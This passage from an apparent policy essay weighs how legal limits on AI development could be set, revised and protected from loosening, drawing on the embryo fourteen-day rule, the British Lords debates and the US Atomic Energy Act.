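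For AI, this means that a developer's ability to build a more powerful model should never count as evidence for letting the developer build it. Better evidence would be that outside experts had tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. Someone other than the developer should weigh that evidence.

But nobody can list in advance the evidence that will matter, and a careful procedure for revising a limit may be far too slow. Britain has spent ten years discussing whether to move its embryo limit, while AI companies release new models every few months. A badly placed AI limit could do a lot of damage in ten years, for instance by delaying safety research.

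To allow speed without making the limit easy to abandon, a law could let a regulator tighten it at once but require a legislative vote to loosen it. This would not help when the limit was too strict, but it would guard against pressure to loosen it, which is the most predictable kind. The American reporting threshold for large training runs had no such protection, so a new president could revoke it on his first day.

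### Cover the substitutes

The law professor Cave writes in *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures* that embryo models often fall into a legal gap in Britain and other countries. A limit on AI training could fail in the same way if developers found a much cheaper training method or got the forbidden ability from many small models working together.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict research on new methods that would greatly reduce the computing power needed to approach superintelligence, but leave scientists free to work on applications such as medical diagnosis. Its precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on certain nuclear topics secret by default.

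That precedent shows how much harm such a rule might do. Finding cheaper ways to train models is ordinary computer science, and thousands of people do it and publish the results. A definition broad enough to stop every substitute would put much of the field under government control, including work that nobody meant to forbid. It would also give researchers a strong reason to move elsewhere.

*A two tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* suggests a narrower approach. It fixes one principle, that no embryo model should ever become able to feel anything, and sets practical limits well short of that point. Most research would stop at the equivalent of about day 28, and some could continue to day 56 under stricter oversight. An AI law could similarly fix its purpose, such as keeping systems under human control, and let a regulator update the list of methods it covers.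 The problem of measurement would return, because the regulator would still have to judge whether a new method threatened that purpose.

### Should early limits be provisional?

All this advice may be premature. People who set a limit before they understand a technology will probably put it in the wrong place, and the mistake will last longer if the limit is hard to change. In evidence to the Lords committee for its 2018 report, the Law Society advised waiting until AI had developed further, and the law firm Kemp Little warned that very specific legislation could be almost out of date by the time it was enacted.

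Much of *AI in the UK* concerns how organisations should share data. The language models that worry governments today barely existed when it was published, so a detailed AI law from that year would probably not have covered them. The embryo rule has aged better, but Appleby and Bredenoord insist that it should not become "a dogma in itself" and that regulations have to adapt as the science changes.

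Waiting to set a limit also has drawbacks. By the time everyone understands a technology, companies have customers and employees who depend on it. Baroness Foster, another speaker in the January debate, cited social media as a case where governments waited until the damage had occurred. Lord Patel, who opposed a moratorium, pointed to the medical and energy research that AI could speed up, so a limit in the wrong place would also do harm.

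The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons was provisional in the sense that it lapsed unless states renewed it. The French fourteen-day limit also comes up for regular revision, but it stays in force unless parliament changes it. The French arrangement is safer for AI systems that might escape human control. If a limit is too strict, people lose time and some benefits until the next review, but if it lapses at the wrong moment, they may get no chance to restore it. An expiry date makes more sense for smaller dangers, where it would force governments to check that an old rule was still useful.

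France has gone seven years or more between revisions, which would be much too slow for AI. Reviews every year or two would keep a limit closer to the technology, but they would give developers a regular chance to lobby against it. Warnock thought only a fixed limit could stop a slide towards ever longer ones, and legislators who reopened an AI limit every year would struggle to persuade people that it was fixed.
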